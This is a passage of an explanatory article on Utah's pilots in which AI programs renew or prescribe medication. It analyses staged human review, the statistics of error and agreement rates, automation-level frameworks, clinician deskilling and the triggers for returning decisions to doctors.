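It is less clear how well the program has to perform. The agreement lists how often doctors agree with the program among its phase one benchmarks but gives no figure there. For another renewal pilot, by Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's program would miss the 98% mark whether its agreement rate is 91% or 97%, although the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

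A doctor's name will still appear on every refill in phase two, but it won't mean that she read the case. This is because the agreement protects a doctor from certain disciplinary action by the state if she is only the named prescriber and relies on the program without dealing with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and the state requires companies to insure themselves or buy malpractice cover.

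### Nolla's first prescriptions

Nolla Health's program, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because it diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. A patient photographs her face and answers questions about her health, and the program chooses among eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild-to-moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems.

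HealthDay (2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor checks every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. The program then prescribes by itself for another 400 patients, and a doctor reviews its prescriptions weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Under the AI office's general rule for clinical pilots, a program must reach a set rate of agreement with its reviewers before it moves to lighter checks.

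Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews, so there is more reason to consider its results independent than Doctronic's early ones. The evidence from before the launch, however, comes from the company. Its chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that its AI agreed with doctors over 96% of the time in internal tests.

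Nolla's first stage is shorter than Doctronic's, even though its program has more to decide. The low risk of Nolla's drugs partly justifies this. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas Doctronic's original list included blood thinners such as apixaban, and a mistake with those can be fatal.

### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose doctors review Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no serious error. If the program's true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance of 100 clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At *p* = 3% this chance is just under 5%, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%. In general, after *n* clean cases the limit is

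*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean cases | Highest true rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 100, as in Nolla's first stage | 3%, or about 1 in 34 |
| 250, as for one of Doctronic's drug groups | 1.2%, or about 1 in 84 |
| 1,250, as in Doctronic's original first two phases | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A program could be far safer than these limits, but error-free cases alone wouldn't prove it. After a single serious error, reviewers would also need many more cases. They would need about 47,000 cases with only one error to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

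The calculation shows why the change to Doctronic's 250 rule matters. If the first 250 prescriptions had been split equally among ten drug groups, each group would have had 25. Even with no serious errors in those 25, the serious error rate could be as high as 11%. Most of the 250 might also have been for vitamins and allergy tablets, which would provide very little evidence about blood thinners. With 250 prescriptions in each group and no serious errors, the upper limit is 1.2%.

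The limits rest on three assumptions and may be too low if any of them is wrong. The first is that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double, so the serious error rate could be as high as about 2.4% even after 250 apparently clean cases. The second is that later patients resemble the early ones, and the third is that the program stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, having learned where it was too cautious. If it does, the count should start again for the kinds of case that the change affects, because the existing results came from an earlier version. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of a related problem she calls scope creep, in which vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny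 again, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains.

Whether 30,000 cases is too many to require depends on the decision. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours, or less than two years' work for one doctor. A company that hopes to renew blood thinners for a whole state could pay for that review. Requiring that many cases would be excessive for acne cream, where an error rate of 1 in 100 might do little lasting harm. When a program is small and its errors are dangerous, no realistic pilot can include enough cases to provide the proof, so the organisation has to narrow what the program may do or keep a person deciding.

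### What agreement proves

Small samples also make pass marks based on agreement unreliable. If a program agrees with doctors in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could be from roughly 89% to 98%. With a pass mark of 95 in 100, a program whose true rate is 93% would pass 29% of the time, and one whose true rate is 95% would fail 38% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%, the state would need agreement in at least 99 of the 100 cases.

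Even a precise figure for agreement isn't a figure for correctness. Suppose each request has one right answer, either to renew or not. If doctors are wrong in a share *h* of cases and the program disagrees with them in a share *d*, the program's error rate *e* must lie between

|*h* − *d*| ≤ *e* ≤ *h* + *d*

If doctors are wrong 5% of the time and the program disagrees with them 5% of the time, the program could be perfect, because every disagreement might be a doctor's mistake. It could also be wrong 10% of the time, if it repeats all the doctors' mistakes and adds its own. To find out its actual error rate, somebody has to establish the right answer independently, at least for a sample of cases, by calling patients, ordering the missing tests and checking later whether anyone came to harm.

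The agreement score also counts every disagreement equally. It falls by one case whether the doctor disagrees because she wants a routine blood test or because she has spotted a lethal combination of drugs. A pass mark therefore needs a separate limit for serious errors, and someone other than the vendor should decide which errors are serious.

### Two rules for moving up

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, sorts AI systems in its 2024 guidance by how much authority they leave to people. A Level 1 system gives a person information or supports her choice. At Level 2 the two work as a team, and the system may carry out decisions while she directs or supervises it. At Level 3 the system decides and acts alone. She can override it at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. The guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2 in detail.

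EASA expects more evidence as a system's authority and the harm from a failure increase, and the manufacturer has to supply it to get approval. In Utah, a program can gain authority while it is in use. Once Doctronic's program sends renewals without a doctor's approval, it would probably be at Level 3, which EASA's detailed guidance doesn't cover. Utah can argue that a refill is easier to interrupt than a flight, and that pharmacists can still refer a doubtful one to a doctor. But the aviation approach has the advantage of not using passenger flights to test whether the evidence is sufficient.

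Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a four-tier set of rules for teams that use AI, mainly in office and software work. At Tier 1 the AI assists a person, and at Tier 2 a person reviews everything it produces. At Tier 3 people check a sample, and at Tier 4 the AI works within set limits with occasional audits. A system can move up a tier only on evidence from the tier below, however capable it is in general. Bara recommends at least three working cycles before the move to Tier 2, five before Tier 3 and eight before Tier 4, with a low error rate and no critical errors.

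The principle is good, but counting cycles is a weak way to measure it, and counting cases would be safer. A team that checks ten pieces of work per cycle, which might last two weeks, would have checked only 50 after five cycles. Even if none of the 50 had a critical error, the true rate of critical errors could still be almost 6%. Bara acknowledges that the thresholds are informed estimates and that nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

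Unlike Utah's pilots, the framework also keeps the AI at Tier 2 or below whenever an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, even if the AI has a mature record on a well-defined task. Doctronic's program would therefore stay in phase one for any drug where an error could be dangerous, while acne creams might eventually qualify for sampling. This limit is cautious, perhaps too cautious where review adds more errors than it removes or where patients go without medicine while they wait. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who wants to remove the limit to show that human review does more harm than good.

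### Can the human take the decision back?

Raising the level of automation in stages is much less risky if people can lower it again. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that people lose this ability because skills deteriorate without use. Yet the operator of an automatic plant has to take over when something unusual has happened and she needs more skill than normal. The first people to supervise a new system learned by doing the job by hand, but their successors may never have done it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, in which people seldom have to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

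A study of colonoscopy suggests that skill can fade within months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

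Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study compared two periods, so other changes could have contributed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, below the earlier rate without it. Such tools usually raise detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. The study is a serious warning, but it can't show how much of the fall came from using AI or whether the fall would last.

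A prescription program could affect doctors in the same way, and stopping it could also require more of their time than is available. Suppose the program handles 2,000 renewals a month and a doctor needs five minutes for each. Reviewing a 10% sample takes her about 17 hours. If the state stops the program, doctors have to handle all the renewals, which takes another 150 hours a month, roughly the working time of one full-time doctor. Without that spare capacity, officials may leave a doubtful program running because patients would otherwise miss their tablets.

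Before giving up the final decision, the organisation should therefore show that it can take the decision back. It could have people decide a random share of cases unaided every month, as Bara recommends for work above Tier 1, and measure their accuracy. It could also switch the program off for a day and see whether the remaining staff can cope.

### When to return to a lower level

Utah's AI office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time, for any reason. But officials may hesitate to use that power when a program is popular and the evidence is ambiguous, so it helps to set the triggers for stopping before the release. Bara deliberately makes demotion easier than promotion. One critical error is enough, and so is an error rate above the limit for two cycles in a row. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval.

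For a prescribing program, the triggers might look like this.

| What happens | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| The program causes one serious harm, or nearly does | Return at once to approving each case, at least for similar cases |
| Errors in the monthly sample exceed a fixed limit | Return to approving each case until the cause is known |
| The vendor changes the program, or the patients or drugs change | Repeat the earlier stages for the affected cases |
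| Reviews fall behind, or reviewers miss planted errors | Cut the program's caseload to what people can check properly |
| Too few people could take over | Train or hire more before allowing any further advance |

The error limit for the monthly sample has to separate bad luck from a real decline. Suppose the organisation accepts minor errors in 2% of renewals, checks 100 a month, and returns to a lower level of automation whenever it finds six or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 2%, it will do this needlessly in about 1.5% of months. If the rate rises to 8%, it will have an 82% chance of detecting the problem each month.

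Serious errors are too rare for this method to catch reliably. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the program handles 2,000 a month, two patients a month are at risk, but a random 5% sample would include one only about every ten months. The organisation needs other ways to find these errors, such as reports from pharmacists, calls to patients and hospital records. Nolla has to report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours, but it can report only the events it learns about.

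Returning decisions to a human can also make patients wait longer for their medicine. The organisation can reduce these delays by returning only the cases in doubt, as Utah did when it removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and let the other renewals continue.
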